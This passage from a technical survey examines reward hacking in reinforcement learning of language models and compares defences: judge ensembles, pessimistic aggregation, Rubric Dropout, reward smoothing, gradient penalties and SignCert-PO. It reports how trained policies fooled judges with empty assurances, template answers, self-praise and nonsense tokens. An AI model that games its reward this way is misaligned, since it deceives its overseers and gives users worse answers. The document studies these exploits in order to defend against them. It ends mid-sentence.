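Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, tried an ensemble of models from different developers. They trained Qwen3-4B on GSM8K's word problems without the answer key. A language model read each solution and answered the question "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the log probability it gave to "Yes". When Qwen judged its own answers, its accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost matching training with the answer key. But in a much longer run, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions filled with empty assurances that the answer must be correct, and the evaluator tended to agree.

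The researchers then averaged the rewards from four evaluators, namely Qwen itself and frozen models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward curve became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training. The policy had learned to produce kinds of empty reasoning that most evaluators rewarded.

This ensemble averaged logarithms, which already penalizes a single low score more than an ordinary mean does. If three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 0.99 and the fourth gives it 0.01, the average logarithm corresponds to a probability of 0.31, while the ordinary average is 0.75. One very low probability would have sharply reduced the policy's reward, so the collapse suggests that the evaluators rarely gave one. The result comes from one task and four small evaluators, one of which was the policy itself.

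#### Nine judges, about two votes

Errors are also correlated among much larger models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. A hundred people had labelled each question, and Kohli counted a judge as wrong when it disagreed with their majority. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, so the nine were worth

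$$\frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.18$$

independent votes. The first five judges provided 1.96 of these, and at this correlation even an unlimited panel would be worth only about 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 questions. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. When the judges were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time. The panel's majority vote was 72.0% accurate, and the best single judge was 71.8% accurate. On two other datasets, the best judge was more accurate than the panel, by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Kohli also tried methods that weight the judges by accuracy or estimate their error patterns. Even with access to the correct labels, these methods recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost because the judges' errors were correlated.

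Some of the measured correlation could come from errors in the standard used to score the judges. Afrin and Shihab show that if this standard is noisy, each of its mistakes counts against every judge at once and looks like a shared error. A majority vote of a hundred people should contain little noise of this kind, though some of the questions were ambiguous. Kohli also found a similar figure of 2.0 votes on a task closer to reward modelling, where judges choose the better of two responses.

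These figures come from fixed questions that no one had optimized to fool the judges. During training, the policy can search for outputs that fool all nine judges, as 51 of these questions did. Choosing one good judge may therefore help more than adding several average ones, and adding a judge that makes different errors helps more than adding another accurate judge that makes the same ones.

### The case for pessimism

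Taking the lowest score from five different reward models lowers a response's score by more when the models disagree about it more. This shifts the expected reward in favour of responses that all the models accept. By contrast, if a developer scores each response with a single reward model, adds fresh noise five times, and keeps the lowest result, every response loses the same amount on average, so no response gains on another.

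With four reward models and the scores used earlier, the mean ranks honest work above an exploit that fools one or two of the models. The minimum does so until the exploit fools all four. Using one model drawn at random gives the same protection as the mean, and so less than the minimum.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty from one formula. They imagine an adversary that shifts weight toward the members with the lowest scores but pays a cost for departing from equal weights. The resulting reward is

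$$\tilde r = -b \log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{-r_i/b}\right)$$

where $b$ sets the cost. If $b$ is very large, the adversary can't afford to change anything and the result is the mean. As $b$ approaches zero, the result approaches the minimum. For the exploit with scores of 1, 1, 1 and 0, the formula gives 0.64 at $b = 1$, 0.52 at $b = 0.5$ and 0.27 at $b = 0.2$. Honest work stays at 0.6, so a moderate amount of pessimism is enough in this case.

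If the members' scores are normally distributed, the formula reduces to the mean minus $1/(2b)$ times the variance, which is the variance penalty. For other distributions, the penalty can be too large. With $\lambda = 5$, the exploit scores −0.19, although no member scored it below 0. A variance estimated from five members is also unreliable, with a typical error of 71% for normally distributed scores.

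Hahami and colleagues suggest setting $b$ equal to the strength of the KL penalty by default, which leaves no extra setting to tune. They don't test this default, and earlier experiments give reason to doubt it. At a KL penalty of 0.01, the default would be $\lambda = 50$, while the successful runs in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* included values of 0.1 and 0.5.

#### What it costs

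Reward models may disagree about a response because it is an exploit, or because it is good in a way that their training data rarely covered. A pessimistic rule lowers the score in both cases. If the scores are normally distributed, the lowest of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean. Suppose the five models' scores for an ordinary answer have a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.1, while their scores for an unusual but better answer have a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.4. The expected lowest scores are 0.48 and 0.43, so training favours the ordinary answer.

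Taking the minimum lowers the reward for right answers more as the ensemble grows. Suppose each member independently scores 10% of right answers 0 and the rest 1. The mean score for a right answer averages 0.9 regardless of ensemble size, but the minimum averages 0.59 with five members and 0.35 with ten. Adding members therefore makes the minimum harder to exploit but less reliable at rewarding good work. A small variance penalty avoids the worst of this problem because one low score doesn't determine the reward by itself.

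In practice, the choice of rule may matter less than having an ensemble at all. Afrin and Shihab had a small language model write 32 solutions to each of 120 GSM8K problems, then used five judges to select one per problem. About 37% of the problems had at least one correct solution.

| Rule | Problems where the selected solution was right |
|---|---|
| Best single judge | 7.5% |
| Mean | 10.0% |
| Minimum | 10.8% |
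| Mean with an uncertainty penalty | 10.8% |

None of the rules differed clearly from the mean. Across all possible panels, using five judges instead of one raised the share of correct selections by 2.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8. The experiment used selection rather than training, and only about 3% of the solutions were correct, so it could have missed moderate differences between the rules.

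#### Errors that leave no disagreement

Disagreement is a poor guide to the errors that matter most for an ensemble. In the model with variance $v$ and correlation $c$, the expected variance across the members' scores is

$$v\,(1-c)\,\frac{n-1}{n}$$

Adding this to the error variance of the mean gives exactly $v$. Disagreement therefore measures the error that averaging removes, but not the error that remains in the mean. With five members and $c = 0.5$, disagreement accounts for 40% of $v$ and doesn't measure the other 60%.

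Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the scores alone can recover the error that all members share. If some responses are better than previously assumed, and every member's error on them is lower by the same amount, the scores stay the same. A group of responses that all members rate highly could therefore be excellent or a shared exploit, and the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty can't distinguish the two cases. Measuring disagreement with less compute, for instance by switching off random units in a single reward model, doesn't avoid this problem. Eisenstein and colleagues suspect that such methods also underestimate uncertainty far from the training data.

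Outside information can separate the two cases, and even a little may help a lot. When Rentschler and Roberts returned to a single evaluator and included the true answer in 1% of its prompts, accuracy declined only slightly in the long training run that had previously collapsed. With true answers in 10% of the prompts, accuracy remained stable. On this task, providing a few correct answers protected against the exploit better than adding three evaluators.

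## Scoring against a random part of the rubric

When the reward comes from a rubric, developers can make it random by leaving out some of the criteria at each training step. Suppose a rubric has five equally weighted criteria and each step scores answers on three chosen at random. An answer that meets three of the five still earns 0.6 on average, as it would on the full rubric. Because expected rewards don't change, the earlier analysis of plain policy gradients implies that this should not protect against an exploit. Yet Yang and colleagues found that it reduced overoptimization. Their experiment is the most direct test of whether deliberate randomness in the reward helps.

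### How Rubric Dropout works

Ordinary rubric training rewards the same criteria at every step, and many of them are generic. A policy that opens every answer with a tidy bulleted summary can satisfy "well-organized" on every prompt, whatever the rest of the answer contains. Yang and colleagues apply the idea of neuron dropout to the criteria, so that the policy can't count on any one of them. Each training step goes as follows:

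1. The policy writes 16 answers to a prompt.
2. A judge grades each answer on every criterion, in a single call.
3. The method drops a random share $f$ of the criteria, usually 30% or 50%, but always keeps at least three.
4. GRPO computes advantages from the scores on the remaining criteria.

If $s_k$ is the verdict on criterion $k$ (1 or 0), $w_k$ is its weight, and $m_k$ is 1 for a kept criterion and 0 for a dropped one, the reward is

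$$\tilde R = \frac{\sum_k m_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k m_k w_k}$$

The method needs no extra judge calls, and evaluation always uses the full rubric.

The method must score all 16 answers on the same set of criteria, so that answers meeting the same criteria always earn the same reward. Suppose two answers both meet criteria 1, 2 and 3 and miss 4 and 5. If the method scored the first on criteria 1 to 3 and the second on criteria 3 to 5, they would earn 1 and 0.33, and GRPO would give these equally good answers opposite advantages.

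### The decline without dropout

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on medical and science prompts. The medical rubrics averaged about 30 criteria and the science rubrics about 27. GPT-4o-mini was the training judge. Every 20 steps, they tested the policy on new prompts with different rubrics. The medical test had 1,000 difficult prompts from HealthBench, a benchmark with physician-written criteria, and the science test had 368 questions from ResearchQA. Both the training judge and a gold judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the answers. The gold judge costs 20 times as much as the training judge.

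In the 8-billion-parameter medical run without dropout, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. On science, the gold score fell 21.5 points from its peak. Late in that run, the answers were largely repeated headers and placeholder lists, and every one reached the length limit.

A gold judge that was only stricter would have lowered the whole curve without bending it downward. The training judge also almost always erred by accepting criteria that the gold judge rejected. When both judges graded the 8-billion-parameter policies' answers at step 600, this happened for 35% to 43% of all criteria, while the reverse happened for at most 3.1%. Mahmoud and colleagues found that such errors became more common during training with the same training judge. Among medical criteria that the judge had newly begun to credit, the share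 that all three of their stronger judges rejected rose from 39% to 65%.

### What dropout changed

The table gives the average gold score over steps 400 to 600, after the peak.

| Task | Model size | No dropout | 30% dropped | 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 8B | 50.4% | 56.8% | 57.4% |
| Science | 4B | 41.6% | 47.0% | 43.7% |
| Science | 1.7B | 34.4% | 36.8% | 37.8% |
| Medical | 8B | 28.2% | 29.2% | 30.1% |
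| Medical | 4B | 23.2% | 23.9% | 26.2% |
| Medical | 1.7B | 16.3% | 18.0% | 16.3% |

The largest gain was 7 points, for the 8-billion-parameter model on science. Even there, the run with 50% dropout fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. The peaks were close, at 69.8% and 67.5%, and on medicine they were almost equal. Stopping the ordinary science run at its peak would therefore have produced a policy about 10 points better than the late dropout policies, but finding the peak requires the expensive judge.

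The gains came mostly from criteria that ask for substance. On medicine, the share of context-awareness criteria that the gold judge accepted rose from 31.3% to 44.0% with 50% dropout, while the share of communication criteria rose only from 35.4% to 35.9%. On science, criteria asking for comparisons gained 14 points and those asking for examples gained 4. The training judge accepted nearly the same share of criteria with and without dropout, so its score would not have shown the difference.

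Dropping more criteria didn't always improve the score. For the 8-billion-parameter model on medicine, the late gold score was 28.7% with 20% of criteria dropped, 28.5% with 40%, and 27.7% with 60%, which is slightly below the run without dropout. Yang and colleagues suggest that at 60% the remaining criteria no longer cover everything that makes an answer good.

#### How much could be chance

Nearly every figure comes from a single training run. Yang and colleagues repeated only one condition in the table, the 4-billion-parameter medical model with 50% dropout. The two runs scored 26.2% and 23.1%, and the table shows the higher score. The same model scored 23.2% without dropout. The 3.1-point difference between the two runs is larger than any medical gain in the table and any difference among the dropout rates, including the apparent failure at 60%.

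*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives a rough estimate of how much science scores vary between training runs. It trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters on science rubrics three times with different random seeds, and the ResearchQA scores ranged from 60.4 to 64.6, with a standard deviation of 2.2 points. If the dropout runs vary as much, the difference between two of them has a standard deviation of about 3.1 points. A gain of 7 points is then unlikely to be chance, but a gain of 2 or 3 points could easily be.

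The consistency of the results is better evidence than most of the individual gains. In all six rows, the run without dropout has the lowest late gold score or ties for it. If dropout made no difference, that would happen about once in 700 tries. With the lower medical repeat substituted, the pattern holds in five of the six rows, and a result at least that good would happen by chance about once in 56 tries. Dropout probably helps, but the size of the benefit is uncertain except for the largest science model.

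### Dropping similar criteria together

Rubrics often state one requirement several times. One medical rubric about nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation common in small children, has three criteria about how rare the injury becomes after age 5. If the method drops each criterion independently with probability 0.5, it drops all three only 12.5% of the time. Otherwise, at least one remaining criterion still rewards the same behaviour.

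Yang and colleagues measured the effect of such overlap on stored answers to eight science prompts. Dropping half the criteria removed only about 20% of the variance in reward within a group. Their second method, Block Dropout, clusters criteria with similar wording before training and drops each cluster as a unit. They estimate that this removes about 30% of the variance.

Compared with independent dropout at the same rate, Block Dropout raised the late gold score in all six combinations of task and model size, by 0.8 to 2.8 points. It also reduced the share of criteria that only the training judge accepted. But the 2.8-point gain comes from the 4-billion-parameter medical model, which had two runs of each method. The comparison uses the later pair, in which Block Dropout scored 25.9% and independent dropout scored 23.1%. In the earlier pair, Block Dropout scored lower, at 25.1% against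 26.2%.

### Reweighting the criteria

Developers could instead keep every criterion and change the weights. *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally* (Tyagi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduced POW3R, which gives more weight to criteria on which the current answers to a prompt differ. In the medical test at 8 billion parameters, Yang and colleagues found that POW3R's late gold score was 27.0%, compared with 28.2% for ordinary training. They suggest that POW3R concentrates training on the criteria the policy is learning to exploit.

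Speed could also explain this result. According to Tyagi and colleagues, POW3R reaches the same plateau as ordinary training in 2.5 to 4 times fewer steps, so by steps 400 to 600 it may have moved further past its peak. That peak, 31.0%, nearly matched the ordinary run's. Yang and colleagues also left out the original method's balancing between categories of criteria and its smoothing of the weights over time. The comparison is weak evidence against reweighting because it rests on one run and a deficit of 1.2 points.

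### Why it might work

Yang and colleagues offer an explanation based on variance. Let $\delta_k$ be an answer's verdict on criterion $k$ minus the group's average verdict. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the answer's advantage is proportional to $u = \sum_k m_k w_k \delta_k$. If the method drops each criterion independently with probability $f$, then

$$\mathbb{E}[u] = (1-f)\sum_k w_k\delta_k, \qquad \text{Var}(u) = f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\delta_k^2$$

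Dropout shrinks the mean by the same factor for every answer, so at this stage its effect differs between answers only in the variance. The variance is largest when an advantage depends on a single heavily weighted criterion. Suppose two answers each lead a rival by 4 points, one because of a single criterion worth 4 and the other because of four criteria worth 1 each. With 50% dropout, both leads average 2 points, but their variances are 4 and 1. The argument is that noise slows learning, so the policy is slower to learn exploits that depend on one criterion. The researchers call this a motivating intuition, not an established mechanism.

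The formula doesn't explain why 50% dropout gave the best result. Yang and colleagues note that the factor $f(1-f)$ peaks there, but they don't rely on it. If uniformly rescaling the advantages has no effect, the strength of the regularization depends on the variance relative to the squared mean, which is proportional to $f/(1-f)$. That ratio rises from 1 at 50% dropout to 1.5 at 60%, so the regularization should keep getting stronger past 50%.

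#### Standardization changes the average

Variance alone would average out over many steps, but GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which turns some of the variance into a change in the average update. In a group of two answers, the advantages are +1 and −1, or 0 for a tie. With 50% dropout, a lead that depends on one criterion disappears half the time, so its average advantage is 0.5. A lead built on four equal criteria disappears only when all four are dropped, so its average advantage is 0.94. Dropout therefore weakens the incentive to satisfy a single criterion, but this effect comes from GRPO's normalization, which happens after the stage that the variance formula describes.

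Now suppose a template meets three of five equally weighted criteria and a substantive answer meets the other two. On the full rubric, the template's advantage is 1. There are ten ways to keep three criteria:

| Template's criteria kept | Substantive answer's criteria kept | Number of sets | Template's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | 1 | 6 | +1 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | −1 |

The template wins seven times and loses three, so its average advantage is 0.4. Training still favours the exploit, but less strongly.

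Dropout also shrinks the advantage of good answers. If the substantive answer met three criteria and the template met two, its advantage would likewise fall from 1 to 0.4. In this small example, dropout has the same average effect as inverting the whole group's verdicts 30% of the time, the kind of noise Plesner and colleagues studied.

Dropout can even help the template. Suppose only the substantive answer meets a crucial criterion worth 5 points, and only the template meets four generic criteria worth 1 point each. On the full rubric, the substantive answer's advantage is 1. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, its average advantage falls to 0.03, because the template usually wins when the crucial criterion is missing. If the four generic criteria are kept or dropped together, the average is 0.25. Whether dropout discourages exploits thus depends on whether they rely on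 fewer criteria than good answers do. Developers could also exempt essential criteria from dropout, which Yang and colleagues mention but didn't test.

Dropout may also act mainly by slowing the policy's learning late in training. By then, the 8-billion-parameter medical policy earned about 98% of the available reward on its training prompts. With about 30 criteria per prompt, its answers to the same prompt would often differ on only one or two. Dropping half the criteria would leave many groups of answers with tied scores, so the policy would learn nothing from them during the period when the gold score was falling.

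The randomness may be unnecessary. The judge has already graded every criterion, so a developer could compute the standardized advantages for all ten sets in the example and average them in a single step. The template would get 0.4 every time, with no noise from the choice of criteria. Yang and colleagues didn't compare this version with theirs.

### Exploits that dropout leaves in place

Some exploits earn undeserved credit from the judge on almost any criterion. In a test in *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026), a separate model deleted the content that a criterion required and left the generic statements around it. GPT-4o-mini, the training judge in the dropout experiments, still credited 82.0% of the criteria it had credited before. It credited 93.1% when generic statements were deleted instead, so the required content made little difference.

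Dropping criteria gives little protection against this. Suppose the judge passes an empty answer on all five criteria, while an honest answer meets three. The empty answer scores higher on nine of the ten possible sets and ties on the other, so its average advantage falls only from 1 to 0.9.

Other judge errors apply to the whole score. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao et al., 2026) added a bonus of 0.5 to the rubric score of any answer that contained self-praise. A Qwen3 model scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training, 47.4 after training on HealthBench prompts without the bonus, and 36.1 after training with it. The paper didn't test dropout, but removing criteria would leave such a bonus intact.

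The weighted sum may also create exploits. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* argues that it lets a policy make up for a missed medical decision by adding easy, unrequested advice. After ordinary rubric training, a 4-billion-parameter model's score on HealthBench's prompt-specific criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate physician-written criteria about whether the answer suited the patient fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The researchers then grouped the same training criteria and required every criterion in a group to be met, which brought the second score back up to 34.9. Rubric Dropout still adds up the remaining criteria, so easy points can still compensate for a missed decision. *RubricArmor* (2026) similarly objects that methods of this kind don't repair the rubric's defects.

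These results also cast doubt on the gold score in the dropout experiments. The gold judge is a language model that makes errors, and because it grades against a rubric, it can overlook faults that no criterion mentions. When Mahmoud and colleagues had three strong judges compare a trained medical policy with the untrained model, the judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts with the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% without it. Yang and colleagues didn't make a rubric-free comparison, so their experiments don't show whether dropout reduces faults that the rubric misses.

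### No comparison with unstructured noise

Yang and colleagues attribute the benefit to changing which criteria count, but none of their reported runs used unstructured noise of equal variance as a control. Dropping half of the criteria removed about 20% of the reward variance within a group, so the masked and full scores had a correlation of about 0.89. A simple control would produce the same correlation by adding independent noise to each answer's score, with half the standard deviation of the group's scores. If this preserved the gold score as well as masking did, the choice of criteria wouldn't matter.

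The comparison between Block Dropout and independent dropout comes closest to testing whether the choice of criteria matters, since both drop about half of the rubric but differ in which criteria they remove together. Block Dropout also removes more of the reward variance, about 30% instead of 20%, so its advantage could come from better-chosen criteria or from more noise.

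## Favouring policies and responses whose reward survives small changes

Smoothing in the strict sense replaces the reward at each point with the average reward of the points around it, whereas adding a random number to a response's score ignores the scores of similar responses. Averaging lowers a narrow peak much more than a broad one. If a reward's errors form narrow peaks and good answers lie on broad ones, smoothing should make training less likely to steer a policy toward the errors.

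### A narrow peak and a broad one

Suppose a single number $x$ describes each response, and $r(x)$ is its reward. The smoothed reward is

$$\bar r(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[r(x+\xi)\right]$$

where $\xi$ is Gaussian noise with mean zero and standard deviation $s$. Let the reward have two bell-shaped peaks, far enough apart not to overlap. Good answers form a peak of height 0.6 and width 1, and a reward error forms one of height 1 and width 0.1, where width means the standard deviation of the bell. Averaging turns a peak of height $h$ and width $w$ into a wider one of height

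$$\frac{h\,w}{\sqrt{w^2+s^2}}$$

| Averaging distance $s$ | Height of the error | Height of the good answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.54 |

After smoothing, the good answers score higher than the error once $s$ exceeds about 0.14. If the error's peak were as broad as that of the good answers, the error would score higher at any $s$. With these peak heights, smoothing can reverse the order only if the error's peak is narrower than 0.6.

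Adding noise to the score leaves both peaks in place, because the average of $r(x)+\varepsilon$ is still $r(x)$, but adding noise to $x$ before scoring changes the average. A developer could therefore score one random neighbour of each response instead of averaging over many, much as one random member of an ensemble can stand in for the mean.

### Nearby images and nearby texts

Deciding which texts are close to each other is much harder. Adding "not" can reverse a piece of advice, while a good paraphrase may keep the meaning and change almost every word. In mathematics, one wrong digit spoils an answer, so the reward can drop sharply right next to a correct answer. Averaging the reward over nearby numbers would give credit to near misses, much like Egashira and colleagues' verifier, which accepted approximate answers and made training plateau.

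Paraphrases are one possible kind of neighbour. *reWordBench* (2025), which tests reward models on inputs transformed in 28 ways, generates paraphrases by instructing a language model to keep the meaning and style. Scoring several paraphrases of every response would take a lot of compute. Paraphrases in the same style would also tend to keep a response's length and layout, so averaging their rewards would not remove an exploit based on either.

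Images are easier, since they consist of numbers. Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, trained image generators on the lowest reward within a small distance $\rho$ of each image instead of the average. They estimate it with one step in the direction that lowers the reward fastest:

$$r\left(x - \rho\,\frac{\nabla r(x)}{\|\nabla r(x)\|}\right)$$

Kim and Sim call the drop from an image's own reward to the lowest nearby reward the sharpness. During one training run, sharpness had correlations of −0.80 and −0.67 with the scores that two other preference models gave the images. Sharpness and the scores both changed during training, so the correlations alone don't show that sharpness caused the lower scores. Training on the lowest nearby reward provides more direct evidence, since it raised the other models' scores with all four training methods tested,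 though some gains were very small. Kim and Sim mention Gaussian averaging as an alternative but didn't try it.

### Averaging over the policy's weights

A policy's weights are numbers even though its responses are text. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, average over them. At each step, their method makes 30 copies of the policy, adds Gaussian noise to each copy's weights, scores the copies' responses, and moves the policy toward the copies that did well. If $J(\theta)$ is the expected reward of a policy with weights $\theta$, the method maximizes

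$$\mathbb{E}\left[J(\theta+\sigma\epsilon)\right]$$

where $\epsilon$ is the noise and $\sigma$ its size. As *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes, this average changes smoothly with the weights even when the reward itself jumps between 0 and 1.

Qiu and colleagues trained a Qwen model to answer concisely, rewarding only how closely the length of each answer matched that of the shortest correct one. Under GRPO with a KL penalty of 0 or 0.01, the model sometimes learned to output short strings of nonsensical symbols. Evolution strategies earned a similar reward without any KL penalty and never produced this exploit. They suggest that when a policy hacks the reward, few nearby policies usually score well too.

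The researchers' second explanation is that GRPO samples every token at random and can produce a nonsensical one, whereas their method always used the most probable token. The experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations, and they acknowledge that they lack direct evidence for the smoothing one.

### Gradient regularization

Ackermann and colleagues keep the ordinary policy gradient but penalize its size, so that training maximizes

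$$J(\theta) - \gamma\,\|\nabla J(\theta)\|^2$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. They argue in three steps that this keeps the policy where the proxy reward is accurate:

1. The penalty steers training toward flat regions, where policies with similar weights earn similar rewards.
2. In a flat region, similar responses tend to earn similar proxy rewards.
3. If the true reward never changes abruptly between similar responses, any abrupt change in the proxy must be an error.

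The third step has a precise form. Suppose the true rewards of similar responses differ by at most $a$, and let $P$ be the share of response pairs that are similar but whose proxy rewards differ by more than $K$, with $K$ greater than $a$. The proxy's Bradley–Terry loss on the policy's responses then exceeds the true reward's by at least

$$2\left(\sigma(K)-\sigma(a)\right)^2 P$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. If $a$ is 0.41 and $K$ is 2.20, which correspond to preferences of 60% and 90%, the excess is at least $0.18P$.

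This proves that sharp changes imply errors, but flat regions could still contain them. The second step also assumes that responses are points in a continuous space and that the policy samples them from a Gaussian distribution, neither of which is true of text. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge both limits and rely on experiments to show that the method works for language models.

#### Estimating the penalty

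The exact gradient of the penalty involves second derivatives, so the researchers estimate it from two ordinary gradients. They compute the gradient $g$ of the training loss, shift the weights to $\theta+\varepsilon g$, where the loss is slightly higher, and compute the gradient $g'$ there. They then restore the original weights and update them with

$$g + \frac{\gamma}{\varepsilon}\,(g'-g)$$

The correction is large where the gradient changes quickly. In the mathematics experiments, $\gamma$ and $\varepsilon$ were both 0.001, so the two $g$ terms cancel and the policy follows $g'$. The correction raised the time for an update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds spent generating responses. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) applies a closely related method to verifiable rewards, but to improve reasoning rather than prevent hacking.

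#### Reference resets

A policy can also reach flatter regions without an explicit penalty on sharpness. The existing technique of reference resets periodically makes the current policy the new reference model for the KL penalty. In theory, $k$ stages with penalty $\beta$ have the same best policy as one stage with penalty $\beta/k$, because each stage multiplies the odds of one response over another by $e^{(r_1-r_2)/\beta}$, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the responses' rewards.

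Ackermann and colleagues tested resets every 200 steps on summaries of Reddit posts, with preference labels from a gold reward model. The gradient jumped after each reset, then shrank once the proxy reward had levelled off. Sharpness and the proxy's errors on the policy's responses shrank with it. Compared with a fixed KL penalty, resets raised the win rate against human-written summaries, measured by the gold model, by 8 to 16 percentage points for three of four policies and barely changed it for the fourth.

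Resets had a benefit beyond weakening the penalty. After 1,200 steps, a run with resets and $\beta=0.3$ had about the same proxy reward as a run with a fixed $\beta$ of 0.06, but a clearly higher gold reward. Flatness may not fully explain this. Each stage also keeps the policy close to where the previous stage ended, and the researchers use this to explain why resets beat a gradually weakening penalty.

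#### Results against a KL penalty

The researchers then tested the explicit gradient penalty, without a KL penalty, on Qwen2.5 models. The table gives win rates against reference answers for instruction following and accuracy for GSM8K's word problems.

| Task and reward | Model size | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, reward model | 0.5B | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
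| Instructions, reward model | 1.5B | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Instructions, reward model | 3B | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| GSM8K, rules | 0.5B | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| GSM8K, rules | 1.5B | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| GSM8K, language model judge | 0.5B | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| GSM8K, language model judge | 1.5B | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

The gradient penalty did best in every row. On instructions, the researchers repeated the whole process two more times for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, and the gradient penalty's lead over the KL penalty ranged from 1.6 to 3.2 points. GPT-4.1 Nano both labelled the preferences and judged the win rates, so any habit in the responses that it overrates would count as an improvement.

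The rule-based reward gave up to 2 points for a correct answer and up to 3 for format. Without a penalty, the smaller policy optimized too much for format. With the gradient penalty, it followed the format slightly less well but solved more problems.

The gradient penalty protected most clearly against hacking in the runs where a model judged the solutions. The judge, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, saw the correct answer and scored each solution from 1 to 5. Policies trained without a penalty learned to fool it with extra brackets and invented tags, and the larger policy's accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. The gradient penalty prevented this collapse, although the smaller policy still finished 15 points below its result with rule-based rewards. The comparison with the KL penalty is less reliable in mathematics than on instructions, because the mathematics runs used a single, untuned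 KL strength.

### How easily an advantage changes sign

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) consider small changes to the reward model instead of the policy. If the reward model wrongly scores a bad response above the group's average, the response's advantage has the wrong sign and training reinforces the response. Their method, SignCert-PO, gives less weight to an advantage when a small change to the reward model would flip its sign.

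A reward model usually turns a response into a list of numbers $h$, called features, and computes the score as $w \cdot h + b$, where $w$ contains the weights of its last layer. In Dr. GRPO, the advantage of response $j$ is then $A_j = w\cdot(h_j-\bar h)$, where $\bar h$ is the group's average features. The smallest change to $w$ that flips its sign has length

$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\|h_j-\bar h\|}$$

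SignCert-PO multiplies each advantage by $1-\epsilon/\Delta_j$, which gives the worst advantage if $w$ can move by up to $\epsilon$. Suppose two responses each have an advantage of 1, and their features lie at distances of 2 and 10 from the group's average, so their values of $\Delta_j$ are 0.5 and 0.1. With $\epsilon=0.2$, the multipliers are 0.6 and −1, so training reinforces the first response less and penalizes the second. In each batch, the method sets $\epsilon$ so that a chosen share of responses, from 10% to 50% in the experiments, gets a negative multiplier.

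The multiplier comes from assuming the worst-case change to the last layer, and random changes would not have this effect. Ono and colleagues point out that averaging the advantage over random draws centred on $w$ gives back $A_j$, because the advantage is linear in $w$.

They compared SignCert-PO with Dr. GRPO and three other defences, including an ensemble of reward models. A gold model judged the win rates against reference responses:

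| Task and policy | Before training | Dr. GRPO | Best other defence | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 47.0% | 60.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 78.3% | 66.0% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 69.1% | 72.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 90.0% | 91.2% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% | 48.6% |
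| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 48.6% | 50.8% |

The 39-point gain over Dr. GRPO in the first row is mostly because Dr. GRPO declined further after its peak. Dr. GRPO peaked at 55.8% before falling to 21.0%, while SignCert-PO peaked at 62.1%. Stopping each run at its best point would leave a gap of about 6 points. SignCert-PO still needed a KL penalty. At a penalty strength of 0.001, the gold reward collapsed with both methods.

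Ono and colleagues expected the method to catch verbose or template-like responses that have large advantages but unusual features. They found that the lowest multipliers went mainly to responses with small advantages, and that the distance between features varied little. They also tried a version that ignores this distance and reduces the size of every advantage in a batch by the same amount. This version reached 54.3% in the first setting, so it gained about 33 of the 39 points without identifying unusual responses.

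The result makes sense if many wrong signs come from near ties, where a small reward error can reverse the order of two responses. Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, proves that when the best responses are nearly tied, a tiny change in the reward can make the best policy jump from one response to another. Rewarding the policy for randomness removes these jumps but makes its behaviour less predictable.

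### Exploits on broad peaks

Smoothing methods work best against exploits that sit on narrow peaks in the reward, but a preference for long answers raises the reward steadily with length. Suppose a reward model adds 0.3 points for each extra sentence. Averaging an answer's reward with those of answers one sentence longer and one sentence shorter gives the original reward. Taking the lowest of the three subtracts 0.3 from every answer, so longer answers keep their full lead in both cases.

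SignCert-PO may even trust such an exploit more than other responses. Its formula can be rewritten as

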